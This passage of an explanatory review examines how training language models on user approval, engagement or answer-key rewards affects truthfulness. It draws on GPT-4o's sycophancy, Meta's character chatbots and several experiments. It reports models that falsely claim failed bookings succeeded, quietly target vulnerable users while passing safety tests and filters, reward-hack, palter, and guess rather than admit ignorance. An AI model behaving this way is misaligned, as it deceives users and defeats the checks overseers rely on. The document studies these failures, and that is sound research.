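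People who worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that early versions trained heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. But they did far better than expected on LM Arena, the public voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, where OpenAI had entered one anonymously. They also greatly increased the number of people using ChatGPT each day, an effect that one person who worked on the model called a "'wow' bump". Engineers kept relying on user signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

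If this is right, OpenAI had been training on user approval for about a year when it added the thumbs reward, which would help explain why GG was also sycophantic. But the evidence comes from unnamed employees, and no published experiment compares GPT-4o with and without LUPO. The lack of improvement in science and reasoning suggests that users preferred the model for something those tests didn't measure, which could have been clear writing and useful formatting as well as flattery. It doesn't mean that GPT-4o became less accurate.

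The possible harm was more serious than irritating praise. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits by November 2025. Some doctors told the Journal that chatbots can trigger or worsen such crises by telling vulnerable people what they want to hear. OpenAI and others say it isn't clear how much the chatbot contributes or whether these people would have become ill anyway. Case reports can't show which is true, because many of a service's hundreds of millions of users will already be unwell.

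### Characters built for engagement

Companion chatbots are a clearer example of training for attention, because keeping people talking is the stated goal. In 2023 Chai Research, which runs a companion app, trained a reward model on signs that users would continue a conversation. Its chatbot wrote several replies and sent the one with the highest score. The company reported that this raised user retention by more than 30%.

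*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger effort at Meta. Users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger can create AI characters and chat with them. Starting from Llama 3.1, Meta made 15 versions of the underlying model between January 2024 and April 2025, seven of them before the public launch in July 2024.

Each cycle began with logged conversations, which Meta filtered for privacy and safety. Trained raters read some of these conversations, or chatted with a character themselves, and ranked alternative replies by how engaging they were. They also rewrote poor replies and marked needless refusals and stock phrases. Meta fitted a reward model to the rankings with the Bradley-Terry formula. It then trained smaller models on what users did after each reply, such as sending another message within ten minutes or reacting with a thumbs-up.

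Next, candidate models generated several replies to prompts from real traffic, and the highest-scoring replies became fine-tuning examples. Reinforcement learning followed, with the main reward coming from the raters' reward model. That reward reflected the approval of raters who had been told to favour engaging replies.

The final check was an A/B test on real users, typically with 10% of traffic on the new model and 10% on the old one for a week. Nie and colleagues define two measures:

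$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bar Y_i, \qquad \text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i A_i}$$

Here $\bar Y_i$ is the share of periods in the week in which user $i$ engaged, $S_i$ is that user's total engagement, and $A_i$ is 1 if the user had any engagement and 0 otherwise. Breadth therefore measures how regularly people engage, and depth measures how much the active users engage. The paper doesn't specify whether $S_i$ counts messages, minutes or something else.

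Seven of the eight versions released after launch improved on the model they replaced, with relative gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. If users had been active on 30% of days, an 8.8% gain would bring that to about 32.6%. Depth can also rise when casual users leave, because it excludes people who stop using the product. If nine casual users send 10 messages each and one enthusiast sends 110, depth is 20 messages per user, but if five of the casual users leave, it rises to 30. This probably didn't drive Meta's results, since the best versions gained on both measures. Version 11 gained 4.5% in breadth and 18.2% in depth, and version 14 gained 8.8% and 11.2%.

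Some of these gains came from image generation rather than from training on preferences. In version 9, characters could generate images on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only model. In version 10 they began offering images unprompted, which Nie and colleagues call the main cause of that version's further 2.1% gain.

### Version 12

One version of Meta's chatbot, version 12, went wrong. Before releasing a version, Meta calculates its win rate, the share of prompts on which a reward model scores the new chatbot's reply above the old one's. Successful versions usually had win rates between 50% and 65% on prompts from user traffic. Version 12's was 70.7%, but its breadth rose by only 0.05% and its depth fell by 2.9%. Its win rate on internal traffic had dropped to 43.7%.

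Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the reward model scored unreliably. This is called reward hacking, and DeepSeek limited its preference-based rewards because of the same risk. Version 12 also used far more emojis, which made its replies seem formulaic. Meta now treats a gap between the two win rates as a warning, and tries to keep the win rate for user traffic below 65% and ideally at about 60%. Later versions within that limit improved engagement again, but the limit is only a rule of thumb because it is based on one clear failure.

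Meta's reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on rankings collected up to September 2024 predicted raters' choices in later live chats only 50 to 51% of the time, which is about chance. A model that included the December rankings predicted 67% of that month's choices. Training on prompts from conversations with the latest chatbot also gave 10.6% more depth than training on prompts from conversations with older versions.

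Meta caught this failure because people chatted less. An A/B test on engagement can detect a chatbot that has become tiresome, but it would miss one that told people what they wanted to hear and kept them talking.

### Cheerfulness without a truth test

Meta's characters became more agreeable in the ordinary sense. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% in version 1 to about 60% in version 15, while the share that lectured the user fell from about 25% to under 18%. Needless refusals on user traffic fell from over 20% to under 5%. All of this could be politeness rather than sycophancy, and the main text of *CharacterFlywheel* lists no measure of sycophancy or truthfulness that could show which it is.

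The nearest substitute is the scores of versions 2 to 7 on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Version 7 got 79.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, against 83.6% for the Llama model it was built from. On hard mathematics problems, it got 50.5% against the Llama model's 68.0%. These scores are from before the public launch, and people who chat with fictional characters seldom need competition mathematics. The tests also don't measure whether a character corrects a user who is wrong.

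The paper's best evidence on sycophancy comes from thumbs-up data. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and pleasantries are common, so a model that predicted thumbs-ups came to favour flattery, which Nie and colleagues compare to OpenAI's problem. Users also tended to skip the button after a clarifying question and press it after a final answer, so the model also came to prefer wordy answers over questions that might have led to better ones. Although the team's stated goal was engagement, it found raw user signals too easy to exploit. Because of these biases, and after the failure of version 12, Meta used its predictions of user behaviour only to help choose examples for fine-tuning, and kept them out of reinforcement learning.

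Some habits grew even when they were not rewarded. In one experiment, Meta removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. A chatbot might pick up a user's enthusiasm for a bad idea in the same way, though Meta does not report testing this.

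### Warmth, daily users and advertising

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B test results look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase and more detailed notes on each update. It later told the Journal that it had adjusted training so that user feedback would not have too much influence. OpenAI described GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, as "less effusively agreeable". Many users found it cold, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

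Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google and asked for "better use of user signals", giving the top spot on the LM Arena leaderboard as an example of the aim. According to the Journal, Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of this approach. A spokeswoman said OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing.

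OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o, which only 0.1% of users still chose each day. It removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, although a small group of devoted users had pleaded with Altman to keep it (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI says that feedback from people who liked GPT-4o's warmth "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic the replies are. It doesn't say whether it used that feedback in the training rewards or only to design the settings. A setting is safer in principle, because it can change the tone for people who want that without teaching the model to agree with everyone.

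OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told the New York Times that people returning to ChatGPT shows that it is useful. Gretchen Krueger, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said that the risks of training chatbots to keep people coming back had been foreseen. OpenAI's own study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or unhappy people may have used ChatGPT more. In either case, a return visit is weak evidence that the last answer was good.

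Advertising gives the company another reason to want those visits. In January, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promised that ads would not influence answers and that the company would not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Ads began in February. By October they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. In early December finance chief Sarah Friar extrapolated from sales around Cyber Monday to put ad revenue at $3 billion a year, up from $2 billion before the holidays. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) notes that the pace may not last and that OpenAI has projected about $35 billion in total revenue for 2026, so advertising is still a small part of the business.

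In January, OpenAI said that ads would not appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health. By August, it allowed some health and finance ads and had changed its advertising rules four times since March, as Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. The system that selects ads runs separately from the one that writes replies, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

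That separation stops an advertiser from changing a particular answer, but it doesn't affect which rewards OpenAI uses to train the model. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how users could trust a model to put accuracy before profit if its training served advertising revenue. There's no public evidence that OpenAI trains ChatGPT that way. But OpenAI's help page on advertising says advertisers can pay by the view or by the click, so more conversations mean more chances to earn. The promise about time spent also allows OpenAI to aim for more daily users, since a company can do that without making any visit longer.

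## What do models learn in experiments that reward approval or attention?

Experimenters, unlike companies updating a live product, can train one model on one reward and compare its answers before and after. Five studies from 2024 and 2025 did roughly this, with rewards based on thumbs-up clicks, shoppers' satisfaction, reviewers' judgments, simulated sales, votes and likes, and changes in political opinion. Training usually made the models less truthful, but the effects range from under half a percentage point to more than 60, and one model invented fewer figures after training. The largest effects come from artificial settings where the rater couldn't see the facts. The evidence from real people is more limited, and a later review found serious bugs in the code behind part of it.

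### Lying about a booking

The year before OpenAI added its thumbs reward, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tried something similar with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. It held short conversations with users played by another language model, which also rated the replies. They trained Llama on these ratings and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising. Their training method, KTO, needs only single conversations marked good or bad, so it suits thumbs data, which doesn't come in the pairs a Bradley-Terry reward model requires.

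The experiment used four settings, including therapy, politics and advice. In the therapy setting, users described a temptation such as drug use, theft or violence, and gave good ratings to a chatbot that supported it. The model learned to encourage them and sometimes offered tips. In the political setting, it learned to agree strongly with extreme views, though it already agreed a lot before training. In the advice setting, users were undecided about something harmful, such as trying smoking. In the simulation, users who went ahead had a good experience and could then rate the rest of the conversation more generously. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.

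In the booking setting, the chatbot tried to book something, such as a flight, but its tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, to carry on as if it hadn't tried yet, or to talk the user out of the trip.

These habits appeared within a few rounds of training, but the strength of the evidence varies by setting. The therapy and political users were designed to reward harmful replies, so those results mainly confirm that a model will learn to do what is rewarded, even when this conflicts with its earlier safety training. Williams and colleagues concede that the advice setting is unrealistic. The booking result is harder to dismiss because no user can penalise an error they haven't seen. A real traveller would give a thumbs-up long before discovering the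 error at the airport.

### Picking out two users in a hundred

Most people who tell a chatbot about a drug problem presumably don't want it to encourage their drug use, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy setting with two kinds of user. "Gameable" users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. The other users seemed independent and preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also did this when the descriptions didn't suggest that the gameable users were gullible, so any cue that separates the two groups may be enough.

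Because the model can read what each user has written, it can treat the 2% differently from the 98%. If it had to treat everybody alike, the feedback from the 98% would outweigh that from the 2%. The thumbs-up rates below are invented.

| Behaviour | Independent users (98%) | Gameable users (2%) | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 80% | 20% | 78.8% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
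| Encouragement for gameable users only | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

Targeting earns the most approval, but only 1.4 points more than giving everyone sound advice. A company comparing overall ratings might not notice such a small gain. Training can still favour targeting, because the idealised formula given earlier reweights the answers to each prompt using only that prompt's rewards, whatever share of users send such prompts. A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so other users' prompts could outweigh those of sufficiently rare users, but Williams and colleagues saw little sign of the effect fading even when the targeted users made up less than 2% of all users.

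Training with paid raters is safer in this respect, because the model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer and can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. A chatbot can infer much more about a user from their messages, and more still if it remembers earlier conversations.

### Why the usual safeguards fell short

Tests run before release may not catch such a model. Williams and colleagues ran two sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues and a standard test for toxic language. Models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as before training, and when only 2% of therapy users had been gameable, there was no difference. The tests consist of general questions that don't involve a dependent therapy client or a failed booking, so they don't trigger the behaviour. The researchers compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that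 appears only when the prompt contains a particular cue.

When another language model read conversations like those used in training, it could spot the harmful replies in the therapy and political settings but was less reliable on the subtler ones about bookings and advice. Outside testers couldn't run even this check, because only the developer has the training conversations.

Two attempts at prevention also had disappointing results. The first mixed examples from public safety datasets into each round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only a little. A model can presumably fit both sources of data by behaving well on the kinds of request found in the safety datasets and badly with dependent users. The added examples improved scores on the public tests, which made the model look safer than it was.

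In the second attempt, GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and removed harmful ones before training. The researchers tried four versions of this filter, which often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming success, but the model learned instead to discourage people from travelling, for example by asking whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the therapy and political settings, the filter flagged much of the harmful material, yet the model still became harmful after training only on the borderline conversations that passed. A filter removes the worst examples, but among the rest, the replies closest to what the gameable users want still earn the highest reward.

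Asking the model to reason in a private scratchpad before replying didn't help either. It nearly always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being, and the reasoning almost never led it to choose a different reply. Its training had included no scratchpads, so the reward hadn't directly shaped this reasoning. Williams and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answer.

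### Knowing the answer and not giving it

The booking model had the error message in its context, so it didn't lie out of ignorance. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this gap between what a model has grounds to believe and what it tells people. They took the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it to mean speech produced without regard to whether it is true.

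Their main test is a simulated shop. A shopper can see only the prices of three products, while the assistant also has a list of their features. The shopper asks for a particular feature, such as an OLED screen. The researchers varied what the assistant knew about the cheapest product, then compared models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

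| What the assistant's list showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The older Llama-2-7B changed in much the same way. Training made the assistant more accurate about products that had the feature, but only because it now answered yes to nearly every question.

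The bullshit index measures how closely a model's claims follow its beliefs. For each statement, let $p$ be the probability the model gives it when asked separately in a multiple-choice question. Let $y$ be 1 if the model tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it says that it is false. Then

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

In this formula, $\mu_1$ is the model's average belief in the statements it calls true, $\mu_0$ is its average belief in those it calls false, $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of its beliefs, and $q$ is the share of statements it calls true. This $r$ is the ordinary correlation coefficient when one of the two variables is yes or no.

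Suppose a model thinks that four products have a feature with probabilities of 90%, 80%, 20% and 10%. If it claims the feature for the first two and denies it for the others, $r$ is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it also claims the feature for the third, the index rises to 0.35. If it claims the feature only for the first and third, its claims are only weakly correlated with its beliefs and the index is 0.86. If it denies the feature for the first two and claims it for the last two, the index is 0.01 again, because claims that consistently contradict its beliefs are still strongly correlated with them.

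RLHF raised the index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting what it knew, not more confused about the products. This conclusion assumes that the model's multiple-choice answers reflect its beliefs, but training could also have changed how it answers those questions. The index also doesn't measure whether the beliefs are correct, so it is best read together with the table of false claims, which doesn't depend on assumptions about what the model believes.

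Satisfaction rose at the same time, with more than 80% of the trained assistant's replies earning the top rating, up 48% from the starting model. The ratings reflected how the conversation felt rather than how the purchase turned out, so the same group has proposed simulating the outcome before anyone gives a rating. Training also made *paltering* more common. Paltering means misleading someone with true statements, such as praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. The estimated loss to the shopper from a reply that paltered nearly doubled after training.

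The changes were much smaller outside the shop. Liang and colleagues counted four kinds of bullshit, and each rose by about 8 to 10% across 2,400 scenarios with other types of assistant.

### Winning customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win purchases, votes and likes. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article.

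GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, each of whom compared two messages and chose one. El and Zou's two printed examples are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the embittered actor from *Galaxy Quest*. In the simpler of two training methods, the model being trained learned to reproduce whichever message the majority picked. In the other, it also learned to predict the characters' comments. GPT-4o then checked messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles for problems. These are the rates of those problems before and after the second kind of training.

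| Problem | Qwen | Relative change | Llama | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% → 1.27% | +39.6% | 2.28% → 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Populist language in campaign statements | 26.69% → 29.87% | +11.9% | 23.02% → 24.97% | +8.5% |
| "Disinformation" in campaign statements | 5.70% → 7.23% | +26.8% | 5.08% → 6.41% | +26.2% |
| "Disinformation" in posts | 1.66% → 4.79% | +188.6% | 7.78% → 5.53% | −28.9% |
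| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | 1.60% → 1.86% | +16.3% | 0.98% → 1.37% | +39.8% |

Nine of the ten rates went up, but most moved by less than two percentage points. The 188.6% increase in disinformation cited in the abstract is Qwen's rise from about 17 posts containing disinformation in 1,024 to about 49. Llama's count fell from about 80 to 57, which is still higher than Qwen's after its increase. Llama's posts also became slightly more popular with the simulated readers, so a model can gain approval while producing less disinformation.

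A post counted as "disinformation" here only if GPT-4o found a number or statistic in it that did not appear in the source, so a false claim with no number in it would not have counted. One post counted because it put the death toll of a bombing at 80, when the article had reported at least 78.

The gains in popularity were also modest. After training, Qwen's posts beat those of the untrained model in 57.5% of contests, where 50% would be a tie, but its sales pitches won only 50.5%. Its misrepresentation rate therefore rose with almost no gain in sales. Two of the three comparisons in El and Zou's abstract also combine results from different training runs. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but in the run with that gain, deceptive marketing rose only 5.7%. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and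 populism.

El and Zou checked whether real people shared the simulated customers' preferences. They showed pairs of pitches from Llama, one written before training and one after, to 38 people who had passed attention checks. In 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), people said the trained model's pitch would make them more likely to buy. The simulated customers had preferred the trained pitches at almost the same rate, 55.9%. The statistical test treats all 925 choices as independent, although each person made up to 25 of them, so the result is less certain than its tiny p-value suggests. The result also shows only that the pitches had become more persuasive. El and Zou did not test whether real customers rewarded the false pitches in particular, and they point out that real people may know enough to penalise invented claims.

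Some results also depended on the simulated audience. When El and Zou replaced the characters with short demographic profiles (age, sex, education, income, and city or countryside), training still made the messages more popular. Misrepresentation in sales messages and populist language still rose, by averages of 18.0% and 19.3%. But the rate of invented figures in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. The results for sales and populism therefore look more robust than those for disinformation.

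### Reviewers with three minutes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge models' answers on tasks where the right answer was known. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a solution to a difficult problem. Both models had about 7 billion parameters.

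For the reading task, the researchers tried one reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and another trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. A pilot study had shown that reviewers typically wrote only two or three simple tests.

Thirty-five freelancers then had three minutes for each reading question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program. Neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

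| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in actual correctness | Very small | Very small | Very small |
| Change in human approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Reviewers' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that reviewers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Random guessing would give an error rate of about 50% on the reading task, so the reviewers were barely better than chance at the start and worse than chance after one of the two kinds of training. Programming reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests for it, so laziness doesn't explain their errors. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test its reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem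 was easier to read and passed 58.3% of the full set, but it failed the reviewer's first test.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness, using the answer key or the full set of tests. Those models became more accurate, and reviewers accepted far fewer of their wrong answers than those of models trained for approval. This supports the idea that the mismatch between correctness and reward caused the problem.

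*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reviewed the code behind these results and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. Chandna and colleagues corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. Human reviewers did judge the answers in the original study, so its results still show that a model trained on a faulty reward can become much harder to check. But they are no longer good evidence that properly implemented RLHF has this effect.

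### Rewarding changed minds

The largest experiment with real people used a different reward, a change in the participant's opinion, which doesn't require the participant to like the model or to come back. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*), 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked with language models about political issues. Each model tried to move the participant towards a particular position, and participants rated their agreement with that position before and after the conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

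The researchers tried two ways of making models more persuasive. They fine-tuned open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. They also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, then used it to select the best of at least 12 possible replies at each turn (best-of-N selection) without changing the chatbot's parameters.

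Selecting replies with the reward model, which favoured persuasive ones, made the open Llama models 2.32 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale but reduced the share of their factual claims that were accurate by 2.22 points. Fine-tuning the models on conversations that had persuaded people raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points. It raised persuasiveness by only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance.

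False claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. The models were most persuasive when they filled a conversation with facts and figures, and reward-model selection added about one checkable claim per conversation. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make things up, it produced more false claims but was no more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues lean towards the view that inaccuracy is a by-product, because a model that keeps producing evidence runs out of good evidence. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven false claims, compared with about one in the average condition.

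Accuracy fell much more between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The later version dates from the same weeks as GG, the version OpenAI rolled back to. But Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't see how OpenAI had trained either version, so they can't attribute the difference to user feedback.

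### Simulated users, small models and AI judges

A fair criticism is that the most alarming results come from simulated users. Williams and colleagues reply that their argument needs only a small minority of real users to reward harmful replies, since the model can identify those users. They add that repeatedly releasing such a model and training it on real ratings would be expensive and possibly unethical. Their first point is reasonable as a description of the mechanism, and the withdrawn GPT-4o update suggests that real users do reward flattery. But a simulation can't measure how many real users would press thumbs-up for encouragement to take drugs, so it can't predict how much harm a real product would do.

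Williams and colleagues also cited the study by Wen and colleagues as supporting evidence from real people. Micah Carroll, who led the simulated study with Marcus Williams, and two other researchers later reported the bugs in the Wen study. With those results in doubt, the best evidence from real people is the persuasion experiment, where the controlled comparison found a loss of about two points. The simulated shop produced much larger effects, with increases of more than 50 points in false claims, probably partly because the reward there depended on a single hidden fact and nothing stopped the assistant from getting it wrong. A political conversation contains several claims, and some participants will recognise a bad one.

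Most of the models were also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and all of them are now old. Williams and colleagues repeated their experiment with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, and problematic behaviour increased there too. Hackenburg and colleagues tested models with up to 405 billion parameters and included leading commercial models of May 2025. Using a reward model to select replies made the commercial models only 0.63 points more persuasive on average, about a quarter of the gain for the open ones. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a heavily trained model writes more uniform replies, so the reward model has less to choose from. This limits what selecting among a dozen replies can achieve, but a company that trained on the reward would also change which replies the model writes.

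Greater ability could make the problem worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, attributes higher sycophancy in larger models to their skill at working out what a user already thinks, although the earlier results from Google's and OpenAI's models conflict on the effect of size. Skill at reading users would matter more for targeting, where a model has to recognise a vulnerable user from a few sentences.

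Language models also did much of the grading, and their reliability depends on what they had to judge. The persuasion study's automatic fact-checker agreed well with professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). In the simulated shop, a judge only had to identify whether a reply claimed a feature, and the claim was then checked against the product list. Judging "empty rhetoric" or "paltering" is much harder. Liang and colleagues' human labellers hardly agreed with one another on such replies, although the AI judge matched the majority's verdict 70 to 90% of the time. El and Zou checked each of their five tests against 20 hand-labelled examples, which is too few to establish error rates for problems that occur in one or two in a hundred messages.

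If an AI judge made the same mistakes before and after training, they would have little effect on the comparison. But training also changes how a model writes, and a style that persuades users may also persuade the judge. The judge would then miss more of the trained model's faults, and the study would understate the harm. The booking experiment gives some reason to expect this, because the model replaced open lies with hints about the weather once GPT-4o-mini was checking for lies.

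## What does a model learn when it is rewarded for correct answers?

The rewards in those experiments could rise without the answers getting any better. Scoring against an answer key prevents this, but it checks only whether an answer is right, not whether the model had good grounds for it. A lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer the model knew. Under the simplest schemes, "I don't know" also gets the same reward as a wrong answer, so models learn to stop saying it. Researchers have tried penalizing errors and rewarding models for stating their confidence accurately. Both help on short factual questions, though penalizing errors can also make a model refuse to answer anything.

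### The arithmetic of guessing

Suppose a model gets 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If its best guess has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing scores $p$ on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing scores higher on average even when $p$ is 1 in 365.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech (2025) show that this holds whatever the model believes about the right answer. They think it largely explains why chatbots still hallucinate (state plausible falsehoods as fact). They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

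The guesses originate in pretraining. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from patterns in the text, so it has to have memorised the date. Kalai and colleagues prove that, roughly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the pretrained model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Later training could teach the model not to guess at such facts, but developers also want high scores on public tests. Nine of the ten influential tests the paper reviews give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but its marking guide may still rate an admission of ignorance below a fair answer with invented details. Web search helps with many questions, but when a search finds nothing useful, guessing still scores better than admitting ignorance.

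### Fewer refusals after training

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this reward on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. Before training, the model answered 23.0% of a set of real search-engine questions correctly and 44.5% incorrectly, and declined to answer the other 32.5%. After training with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, it never declined. Its accuracy, the usual measure of improvement, rose 14 points to 37.0%, but wrong answers also rose to 63.0%, so users would have read many more falsehoods.

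The same thing happens with questions that have no answer. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. To test the models, they had OpenAI's o3-mini remove a necessary fact from each problem or make it vague. One original problem asked which number had been erased from a list of consecutive whole numbers starting from 1, given the average of the rest. Without the starting point, the problem has endless solutions, but a model trained in the usual way assumed that there had been 18 numbers and answered 37. On a separate set of unanswerable word problems, one model's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8% after training.

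To remedy this, the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. On their own test, Qwen2.5-7B then refused 73% of the time, compared with 1% after ordinary training. Accuracy on solvable problems mostly fell by five points or less, though it fell by up to ten on one small set. The model also refused 94% of the time on factual questions such as where all the aliens are. That figure may overstate the method's success, because the solvable tests were all mathematics and so couldn't show whether the model had started refusing every factual question.

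### A price on errors

Declining an impossible question is easier to teach than declining one that has an answer the model doesn't know, because nobody can label the second kind in advance for every model. A penalty for errors avoids the labelling. Give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. A model whose best answer has probability $p$ of being right can then expect to earn

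$$p - \lambda(1-p) = (1+\lambda)p - \lambda$$

by giving it. This beats the 0 for abstaining only if

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Answer only if more than | Expected score when 60% sure | Expected score when 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% sure | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% sure | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% sure | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% sure | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Some school examinations have long worked this way, including older versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want the main public tests of AI to do the same and to state the threshold in the instructions, so that developers don't have to guess how much caution the examiner wants. (Their paper gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but by their own formula it is 3.)

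Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained with this reward in *TruthRL*, setting $\lambda$ to 1. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's results on CRAG, a set of factual questions, when it could consult retrieved documents.

| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 |
| Reward for right answers only | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 |
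| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |

The three-way reward halved the number of wrong answers compared with rewarding right answers alone, but it also lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. A developer who compared the two models on accuracy would therefore choose the one that gives twice as many wrong answers.

The last column shows what Wei and colleagues call truthfulness. The three-way reward trains the model directly on this measure, so a high score mostly confirms that the training worked. CRAG was also one of the better cases. Across four sets of questions, the three-way model got 44.4% right with documents, against 52.2% for the model rewarded only for right answers. Without documents, it got 31.0% right, slightly less than the 32.1% it got before training, though its wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%.

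### Paying for honest confidence

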